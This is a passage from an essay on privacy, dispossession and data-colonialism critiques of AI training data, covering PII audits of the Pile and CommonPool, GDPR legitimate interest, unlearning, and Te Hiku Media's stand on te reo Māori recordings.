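Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a public training collection of 383 billion tokens. Their software found about 16.4 million strings that looked like email addresses, and they estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 12.6 million were genuine. They also estimated that the Pile held 4.4 million IP addresses and about 280,000 North American phone numbers. An earlier audit, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), estimated that two other collections, C4 and RedPajama, held 7.6 million and 35.2 million email addresses respectively.

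Subramani and colleagues then took 483 genuine items of personal information and prompted models trained on the Pile with the text just before each one. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6 per cent of them exactly, including nearly a fifth of the email addresses. The smallest completed 2.7 per cent. These are small, old models, and their developers had not removed personal details from the Pile, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Someone who already has the preceding text can usually find the original page too, unless the writer has taken it down.

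Contact details are easy for software to find and therefore to remove, but more revealing material is harder to count. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl's archives. They found credit cards, passports, birth certificates and information about children's health. They estimate that the whole collection holds at least 136,000 résumés and that its face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. CommonPool is for training models on images, so these figures don't show how often such material appears in text collections. But it comes from the same crawls, and the material remained even though CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people's privacy.

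### A public post and a deleted one

Someone who posts a restaurant review under their own name has little reason to complain if a chatbot uses it to recommend restaurants, because they keep the review and it still serves much the same purpose. Other public posts are less simple because, as *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) puts it, "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". The paper describes a case in which researchers got a language model to produce contact details that a person had put on a page of the code-sharing site GitHub. The person had posted them for people interested in the code, but a model may give them to anyone.

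Hong and colleagues found a photo of a high school student at a queer event, with the student's name in the caption. (They changed details in their examples to protect people.) The student had sent the photo to a news site for an article and had presumably expected its readers to see it. Dispossession adds little here, because the student lost neither the photo nor any income from it, and contextual integrity explains the wrong much better.

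The comparison with dispossession is stronger for posts that their writers have deleted. People who take down something they wrote at nineteen normally make it hard to find, even if a few readers kept copies. CommonPool still partly allows this for images, because it lists their web addresses and anyone who wants them has to download them again. About a fifth of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked. Text collections usually contain the words themselves, as CommonPool's list contains the captions, so deleting the original page doesn't remove them from the collection.

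The writer has then lost the power to delete the text, which they had before the company copied the page. This loss comes closer to separation than anything else that happens to personal text. But it differs from enclosure, because the company does not gain the power to delete and has no use for it.

### A post about someone else

Suppose a man writes on his blog about his sister's drinking. He holds the text, so only he could be dispossessed of it. If an AI company bought the post from him at a fair price, it would dispossess nobody, but his sister would have as much reason to object as if it had taken the post without asking. The theory of contextual integrity distinguishes the person who sends information from the person it is about, so it can account for her complaint. Her brother probably broke a norm of family life by publishing the post, and the company then spread the information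 further.

The sister may also find that nobody takes responsibility. Hong and colleagues report that someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of images and captions, and asked for their removal. One of the collection's makers replied that removal was up to the website hosting the images, since the collection held only links to them.

### A grief forum

A forum for widowed people might leave its pages open so that the newly bereaved can find them through a search engine. Members know that strangers read the forum, but they write for people who have suffered a similar loss and may answer with their own stories. The transmission principle is therefore something like reciprocity, and a crawler that copies ten years of posts in an afternoon does not follow it.

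The company could still argue that the training serves the forum's own purpose of comforting the bereaved. A chatbot trained on thousands of such conversations might help a widower who would never join a forum. But members who learn of the scraping may write less or close the pages to outsiders, and the newly bereaved would then lose the forum. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. The training would be easier to defend if the company had first asked the members and they had agreed.

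If the company removed every name and identifying detail, and its model never repeated a sentence from the forum, most of the privacy complaint would disappear. Some members would probably still resent the company for charging for comfort that its model had partly learned to give from what they wrote about their bereavements. Privacy theory does not explain that resentment well. Critics who speak of dispossession explain it better, because they object to private gain from something that people gave one another. But dispossession implies a loss, and there is none here unless members leave and the forum declines as Stack Overflow did.

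### Legitimate interest

European law treats personal text as a matter of privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers information about identifiable people whoever wrote it, so it protects the people a blogger writes about as well as the blogger. A company needs a legal ground for using such information. Consent is one, but AI companies mostly rely on another called "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without consent if the use passes a three-step test.

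The EDPB's 2024 opinion explains how the test applies to AI. First, the company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, and developing a chatbot can qualify. Second, the use of personal data must be necessary, so it fails the test if the company could achieve the same purpose without it. Finally, the company's interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. That depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, given where they posted, their privacy settings and whether they know the information is online. These factors resemble Nissenbaum's norms.

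A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need people's consent, but they can object for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. This is weaker than an ordinary opt-out because the company can sometimes refuse.

Meta tested this arrangement in 2025, when it announced that it would train on public posts by adult users in Europe. The Decoder reports that the data included names, profile photos, comments and likes, but not private messages, and that German users had until late May to object or make their profiles private. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May and held that Meta's plan complied with the GDPR, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), explains that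 Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI assistant.

The court was deciding an urgent application, so a full trial could end differently. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, told Computer Weekly the same, but added that if even Meta could rely on legitimate interest, many other companies probably could too.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, extend the same approach to scraping. The law firm Slaughter and May reads them as making legitimate interest the most likely legal ground and effectively ruling out consent. Another firm, Reed Smith, says companies are much more likely to pass the test if they filter out personal details, publish lists of the sites they scrape, offer an opt-out and take steps against memorisation.

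A right to object works better against Meta than against a crawler, because Facebook users have an account and can find the objection form. The sister in the earlier example may not know that the blog post exists, let alone which companies have copied it. The EDPB says in the draft that scraping "often occurs without data subjects being aware of it".

In October 2026, the EU's member states approved a change to the GDPR that creates massive loopholes for AI, according to *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* by the privacy campaign group noyb. The phrase "digital expropriation" recalls Marx's description of the Enclosure Acts as "decrees of expropriation". The comparison fits in that legislators are weakening an existing right for the benefit of private companies. But that right lets people limit how others use information about them, and the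 change doesn't make any company the exclusive owner of that information.

American law offers less protection to begin with. Hong and colleagues explain that privacy laws in California and Oregon exclude much publicly available information from their definition of personal data. Under such laws, a company can argue that many public posts are not protected.

### Why deletion after training is hard

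A company that can find a post in its files can delete it, but removing the post's effect from a trained model is much harder. During training, each passage changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and later passages change the same weights again, so no part of the model corresponds to one person's post. The only sure way to remove the effect is to retrain the model without the post, which no company would do for a single objector.

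Developers can instead filter the model's output to block a particular name or address, but the information may still be in the weights. They can also adjust the weights to make the model worse at recalling it, which is a form of unlearning, but it is hard to confirm that nothing remains. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft as conceding that what a model has learned "cannot, today, be easily unlearned".

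The loss is therefore hard to reverse, as the loss of an enclosed common was. But that alone does not make it dispossession, because many invasions of privacy are irreversible too, such as when a neighbour learns a secret. The loss may also fade, as the loss of land did not, since developers replace their models often and can leave the post out of the next one. That is little help if the developer has published the weights or other companies have copied the same page.

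European law can also let a company keep what it gained. The EDPB considered a company that unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes the model anonymous, meaning the chance of anyone getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB says the GDPR no longer applies to that use and the unlawful training should not affect the model's operation. Regulators can still punish the original breach.

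This is a reasonable result for someone worried about privacy, because the model no longer reveals anything about them. Someone who thinks of the training as dispossession will see it differently, since the company still has a model built partly from text it had no right to use. A member of the grief forum would have what she wanted if she objected only to strangers learning her husband's name, but she would have gained nothing if she objected to the company profiting from the forum.

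## The comparison with colonialism, and Indigenous languages

Privacy law offers little to people who mainly object to a company profiting from their lives. Couldry and Mejias have built a general theory, which they call data colonialism, around that objection. Unlike Thatcher and colleagues, they insist in *The Costs of Connection* that there is "nothing metaphorical" about it.

### A new landgrab

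Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, begin with the European empires, which took land, minerals and the labour of enslaved people, and so supplied the wealth on which industrial capitalism grew. Marx mostly treated this plunder as a prelude to capitalism. Couldry and Mejias side instead with historians such as Sven Beckert, who puts slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history. They find Harvey's version of Marx's idea more useful, but object that he explains dispossession through capitalism alone, when seizing land was the central act of colonialism.

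Couldry and Mejias regard data collection as another landgrab. They argue that companies now take human life, in the form of records of what people do and say, and use it to build a new stage of capitalism. The methods differ from those of earlier colonialism, but they think both serve to acquire resources on a vast scale and extract value from them. On this view, people in London or New York can be colonised, just as people in Lagos can.

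Colonial powers also needed a justification, and one of the most common was that the land belonged to nobody. Couldry and Mejias cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that companies and governments treat data the same way, as "just there" for the taking. Suleyman's description of the open web as freeware fits this pattern well, because it treats text that people wrote as if it belonged to nobody.

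Most of their examples come from apps. The novelist Sally Rooney, for example, used an app to remind her to drink water, which turned a bodily function into a source of data. In October 2025 Couldry extended the theory to generative AI. *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (Bruns, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Bremen that AI models capture all human communication and creativity, and that they could not exist without copyrighted content. An essay in the Green European Journal links artists' complaints of theft to the history of empires harvesting culture as a resource. Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here’s How We Stop Them* begins with lawsuits by novelists, artists and newspapers, and accuses the companies of a new "Doctrine of Discovery", the legal theory under which European powers claimed lands where Indigenous people already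 lived.

### Objections, and how Couldry and Mejias answer them

The most obvious objection is that scraping involves no violence. Segura and Waisbord, who study media in Latin America, argue that the methods of data collection are therefore not colonial, and prefer the term "data extractivism". Irene Fubara-Manuel, writing in *Dialogues in Data Power* (Jarke and Bates, 2024), makes the point with the case of Rajyadhar Kōnāi, a Bengali road contractor. The British official William Herschel took Kōnāi's handprint in place of a signature on a deed and later sent it to Francis Galton, who went on to establish the science of fingerprinting. Britain now demands more data at its border from citizens of its former colonies than from many other travellers. Fubara-Manuel calls this a "second-degree extraction" from people whom the empire had already treated as things. Colonised people had no terms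 of service to accept, and using the word "colonisation" loosely hides that history.

Couldry and Mejias agree that the two periods differ in physical violence, but reply that colonial rule itself came to depend less on force and more on law and science. This is partly right, since treaties, taxes and land courts took a great deal of land without a battle. But those methods worked because an army could enforce them, which is not true of web crawling. They also say that the absence of violence merely confirms how many means dispossession can use. If violence and its absence both fit the theory, neither helps decide whether a particular case is colonial.

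In a 2017 article on online work, published before *The Costs of Connection*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli raised a different worry, that talk of colonialism turns colonised peoples into mere victims. He thought that loose comparisons treat any unequal relation between countries as colonial, and place formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency". The comparison also fits the facts badly. France and Spain had large empires but buy little of the cheap piecework sold on online platforms, while American buyers reach workers in countries such as Pakistan and Ukraine that were traditionally outside American influence. Casilli prefers "coloniality", a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule.

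Couldry and Mejias accept that local histories shape how people resist, and they helped start a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the countries that joined neither side in the Cold War. It calls for boycotts of extractive technology, taxes on large technology companies and people taking back the data they generate. This answers the charge of passivity reasonably well, but it does less to answer Casilli's complaint about the facts, because their theory applies everywhere, regardless of which countries colonised which others.

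Densua Mumford, a scholar of international relations, finds the concept of data colonialism useful but thinks it neglects ways of knowing. The Latin American theorists on whom Couldry and Mejias draw hold that Europe's decisive step was to treat its own standpoint as objective, which gave it a licence to destroy other peoples' knowledge. Mumford argues that data colonialism is mostly a theory of resource extraction, so a reader could accept all of it and conclude that better privacy law would solve the problem. Couldry and Mejias put "epistemic violence", the overriding of other people's knowledge, at the core of their 2021 account, but Mumford seems right that the theory would work much the same without it. This weakness matters far more when the text taken is a ceremonial story that only certain people may tell than when it is a restaurant review.

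The last objection is that the theory covers too much. Clément Le Ludec, also in Jarke and Bates's book, studied people in Madagascar who process data for French AI companies. The project interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors and sent a questionnaire to 296 workers, who usually earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. Of 48 digital firms in the country's tax-free zones, French entrepreneurs owned 26 and Malagasy citizens owned nine. The workers need fluent French, the language of the former colonial power, which many learned at school. Le Ludec thinks this industry grew directly out of the old empire, and that it is a mistake to use one concept for both these workers and Instagram users. In *Uneven development*, Halpern also warns against broad analogies between past empires and today's platforms.

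Couldry and Mejias reply that critics need a general theory because companies make the same claims on data almost everywhere. They add that such a theory need not treat every place alike, and say the consequences are worst where data collection meets the legacy of older colonialism. They also refuse to call data collection slavery, citing Frederick Douglass, who complained in the nineteenth century that people called every bad thing slavery. The same caution could apply to "colonialism". *The Costs of Connection* opens with the Bororo of Brazil, whose land soldiers and settlers seized, and soon reaches Rooney's water app. A concept that fits both leaves out most of what happened to the Bororo.

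### Settler colonialism

Theorists of settler colonialism use a much narrower concept. In a settler colony, such as Australia, Canada or New Zealand, the newcomers stay and build their own society on Indigenous land. Patrick Wolfe, the most cited scholar on the subject, wrote that settler colonialism "destroys to replace". Kauanui (2016), in *A Structure, Not an Event*, explains that Wolfe meant the elimination of Native people as Native people, whether by killing, removal from the land or assimilation. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe describes assimilation as a way of getting rid of Indigenous people by turning them into settlers.

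Wolfe called invasion "a structure not an event" because the settlers' society still needs the land, and so still needs the earlier owners to disappear. Kauanui illustrates this with Jean O'Brien's study of more than six hundred local histories from New England. The writers of these histories declared the region's Indians extinct while many still lived in the same towns, and dismissed those neighbours as too "mixed" to count. If there were no Indians left, nobody could claim the land. Kauanui also complains that many scholars repeat Wolfe's phrase without engaging with the theory or with Indigenous peoples.

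Glen Coulthard, a political theorist from the Yellowknives Dene First Nation in northern Canada, applied Marx's account of dispossession to Canadian colonialism. According to Nichols, Coulthard moves the emphasis "from the capital relation to the colonial relation". Marx cared about dispossession mainly because it produced wage workers. Canada mainly wanted Indigenous land and often had little use for Indigenous labour, so an account centred on wage workers misses most of what happened. Coulthard found support in Marx's late work, which included notebooks on non-Western societies and an 1877 letter denying that the chapter on primitive accumulation was a theory of how every people must develop.

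Coulthard also warns that in Canada, the land settlers might like to reclaim as a commons already belongs to particular Indigenous peoples. Text raises the same difficulty, because what a programmer calls the public domain may include stories that a people never offered to everyone.

Nichols's point that taking land forces people to move also applies here. Living elsewhere permanently changes a community, and Nichols adds that most people regard their homeland as irreplaceable, so that no payment could make up for losing it, even in principle.

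### The English novelist

If an AI company copies a Leeds novelist's English-language books from a shadow library, it has colonised her under Couldry and Mejias's theory, because it has taken something from her life, along with the work of millions of others, and turned it into profit.

On Wolfe's account, using a novelist's books to train AI is not settler colonialism. Settler colonialism "destroys to replace" because settlers need the previous occupants gone. The phrase may sound apt now that machine-written novels compete with hers, but an AI company gains nothing when she stops writing and could use her next book. Crawlers do keep coming back, so the taking is continuous, but that isn't enough to make it settler colonialism, since a landlord also collects rent continuously without being a settler.

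Coulthard's colonial relation is also missing. No foreign government rules the novelist's people or denies that they are a people, and her language spread across the world partly because Britain colonised so much of it. Nichols's test gives the clearest result, because the copying doesn't force her out of her house in Leeds. Money could also repair much of the wrong. Most rightsholders in the Anthropic settlement were willing to accept money for the piracy, even if many would have preferred more.

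None of this shows that the company treated her fairly. It shows that a settler colony is a poor model for what it did.

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in 2012 that such comparisons can do harm. They wrote that decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous peoples and recognising their sovereignty, not improving schools or societies in general. Settlers who use the word as a metaphor can feel that they have joined the struggle without giving anything back. Tuck and Yang called such manoeuvres "settler moves to innocence", and one of them is to describe every kind of oppression as colonisation.

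Couldry and Mejias take the warning seriously. They quote Tuck and Yang's remark that decolonisation "is not an approximation of other experiences of oppression", and reply that data colonialism is no approximation either. But this applies the remark to colonisation instead of decolonisation, which weakens the reply. Dropping the word "metaphor" does not change what the theory's supporters ask for, and their programme of boycotts and taxes would not return any land. In *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias (2019) makes the more modest claim that even privileged people can learn from those who have resisted colonialism for centuries. This claim survives the objection, because the novelist can learn from them without claiming to be one of them.

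### Te Hiku Media

Indigenous languages come much closer to the literal sense. In 1867 the New Zealand government made English the language of its schools for Māori children, and for generations teachers punished pupils for speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. By the 1970s only about a fifth of Māori spoke it fluently, mostly older people. This was assimilation in Wolfe's sense, and settlers and the Crown acquired most Māori land over roughly the same period. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that the language was a *taonga*, a treasure that the Crown had promised to protect in the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. Te reo became an official language the next year.

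Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, grew out of a radio station founded around 1990. Over the decades it built an archive of interviews with elders, including native speakers who had learned Māori before schools drove it out of many homes. Learners wanted transcripts, but transcribing by hand is slow and few people had the skill. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, and its technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, who is Native Hawaiian, decided to build speech recognition software to do the work.

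Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with the correct text, and hardly any existed in te reo. In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori community groups to compete for prize money by reading sentences aloud on a website. In ten days about 2,500 people made roughly 200,000 recordings, more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used free software from Mozilla to train a model that got about 86 per cent of words right, and later reported 92 per cent.

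Lionbridge, an American company that supplies data to technology firms, was soon offering Māori speakers about $45 for an hour of recorded speech. Te Hiku refused to sell. Its leaders objected that outsiders who had once beaten the language out of Māori children now wanted to sell it back to Māori as a service.

Te Hiku instead wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from and does not claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use them must ask, respect Māori values and the limits of what the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefit back to Māori. The licence rules out uses such as surveillance and discrimination. According to the licence, Te Hiku does not publish everything because few Māori have the money and engineers to profit from open data, so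 opening it would mostly help companies that do.

This directly challenges the open-source view that sharing benefits everyone. Katyal and colleagues want more openness so that outsiders can build rival models, but Te Hiku worries about who those outsiders would be. Mejias and Couldry, in *Data Grab*, present Te Hiku as a hopeful example of resistance from below. The case is also good evidence for Casilli's argument, since the Māori here are engineers and negotiators as well as people with a grievance.

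### Speech models trained on web audio

The licence protects only what Te Hiku holds, and te reo is in many other places on the web. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio collected online. By OpenAI's count, about 1,400 of those hours were in te reo Māori and over 300 in Hawaiian. OpenAI did not say whose recordings they were and announced no agreement with any Māori body. Te Hiku's team called Whisper another case of colonisation.

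Whisper made several times as many errors in te reo as in English. The 1,400 hours may also have contained less Māori than the label implied. OpenAI's researchers found that much of their supposed Welsh data was English that the language-sorting software had mislabelled. Whisper is now four years old, so its error rates are poor evidence about current systems. But its mistakes created a risk that English speakers would hardly notice. Anyone could use Whisper to produce thousands of faulty Māori transcripts and post them online, where learners might copy them and later models might train on them.

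In 2025 the volunteer who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia asked for its closure because people who did not speak the language had filled it with machine-translated articles full of errors. Such text is a nuisance in a language with millions of good pages, but in a small language it can outweigh what fluent speakers have written.

The Whisper case meets some of the six conditions better than the novelist's does. Māori have a strong claim to prior holding, since a public tribunal had recognised their language as a treasure under a treaty. OpenAI also took the recordings without any exchange with Māori institutions. Individual collections of recordings matter more, too. A developer can drop a crime writer's books and barely change its model, but it cannot build a Māori model without the few large collections of Māori speech. The objection that copying did not cause the loss is therefore much weaker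 here than in the novelist's case.

Separation is as hard to show as before, because nobody lost the ability to speak te reo when OpenAI copied the recordings. OpenAI also fenced nothing off, since it published Whisper's weights for anyone to use free of charge. Te Hiku's team still objected, because their complaint is about authority over the language, which the release of the weights made harder to recover. They also feared that Māori would come to rent tools for their own language from foreign companies. That has not clearly happened, partly because Te Hiku built its own tools.

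### Collective consent and the CARE principles

Lionbridge's offer to individual speakers raises a problem that the earlier cases did not. A speaker who accepted $45 for an hour of talk would have made a fair sale by ordinary standards, without theft or force. Te Hiku objected that one person cannot sell something that a whole people holds.

Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. A well-known version is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, data should benefit the people it came from, and those people should decide how others use it. Anyone who works with the data must be able to show how the work supports those people, and must weigh harms and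 benefits as they see them, including harms to later generations.

The alliance wrote these principles partly in answer to the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers how easily data can move, but not who gains when it moves or who may stop it. A recording of an elder could meet every FAIR requirement even if the elder's descendants had no say in how it was used.

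Collective consent has some standing in international law. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Under the declaration, states should also provide redress for cultural and spiritual property taken without "free, prior and informed consent". The declaration is not a treaty, so nobody can sue an AI company under it directly. It also gives little guidance on how a people should reach a decision, which is the hardest practical question. Te Hiku has strong ties to the peoples of the far north, but te reo has dialects, and Māori belong to many separate *iwi*, or tribal nations, with no single body that speaks for all of them.

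Collective control can also conflict with the freedom of a group's individual members. A Māori podcaster may want every AI system to learn from her programmes, and it is not obvious that her relatives should be able to stop her. Te reo is also an official language that many non-Māori New Zealanders learn, and Parliament and government departments publish in it. A claim over an elder's recorded stories is therefore much stronger than a claim over every sentence in the language.

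### Why copyright fits these cases badly

Copyright depends on who wrote a particular work and when. A traditional story may have no known author, and if it has one, the right expires some decades after the author's death. The oldest stories, which may matter most to a people, are therefore usually free for anyone to copy. Copyright does not protect a language, and it does not distinguish between a story that anyone may hear and one that only initiated people may tell.

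Copyright can give control to the wrong person. The law often treats whoever made a recording as its owner, which for much Indigenous material means an anthropologist, a missionary society or an archive. The Lakota Language Consortium, a US non-profit, spent years recording Lakota elders and copyrighted the dictionaries and textbooks it made with the material. Some families then had to buy, or ask permission to use, materials based on their grandparents' speech. The consortium said that it was preserving the language and that copyright protected the material from misuse. In 2022 the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe voted to banish it.

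This case resembles enclosure more closely than anything in the Whisper case, because copyright gave an outside organisation the power to charge the people the words came from. But the elders had agreed to the recordings, and the organisation was not an AI company. Stronger copyright, which novelists often ask for, would have strengthened the consortium's position.

In 2011 New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal recommended that *kaitiaki*, the guardians of particular Māori cultural works and knowledge, should be able to object to offensive uses, and that commercial users should have to consult them and in some cases get their consent. It did not recommend giving the guardians ownership. This approach suits training data better than copyright does, because how much control the guardians have depends on the material. But it would do little about a company that trains its models in another country.

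### Speakers who want their languages in AI

Many Indigenous people want companies to include their languages. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at the University of Waikato, worked for years to get the Māori language into mainstream software and helped Microsoft add it to its translation service in 2019. The government of Nunavut, the mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada, worked with Microsoft to add Inuktitut in 2021. The territory's legislature publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, and researchers had already matched about 1.3 million sentence pairs from them. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer who once worked on Amazon's voice assistant, builds speech recognition for Indigenous languages in North America and wants the communities to own the data.

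There is a serious argument for including Indigenous languages in training data. Children talk to their phones, and if a phone works only in English, they will speak English to it. A people who keep their recordings from every large developer may protect their language from misuse but also give young speakers another reason to stop using it. Where a language has only a few elderly speakers left, waiting for ideal terms could mean nobody records them.

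But supporters of inclusion seldom defend scraping. Nunavut, where most people are Inuit, chose to take part through its elected government, and Running Wolf's position on ownership is close to Te Hiku's. Bot Populi uses the term "extractive inclusion" for a company adding a people's language to its model without giving them any part in the decision. Te Hiku avoids both exclusion and scraping by making its own tools and sharing data with partners who accept its terms. That takes money, engineers and a trusted local institution, and few communities with small languages have all three.
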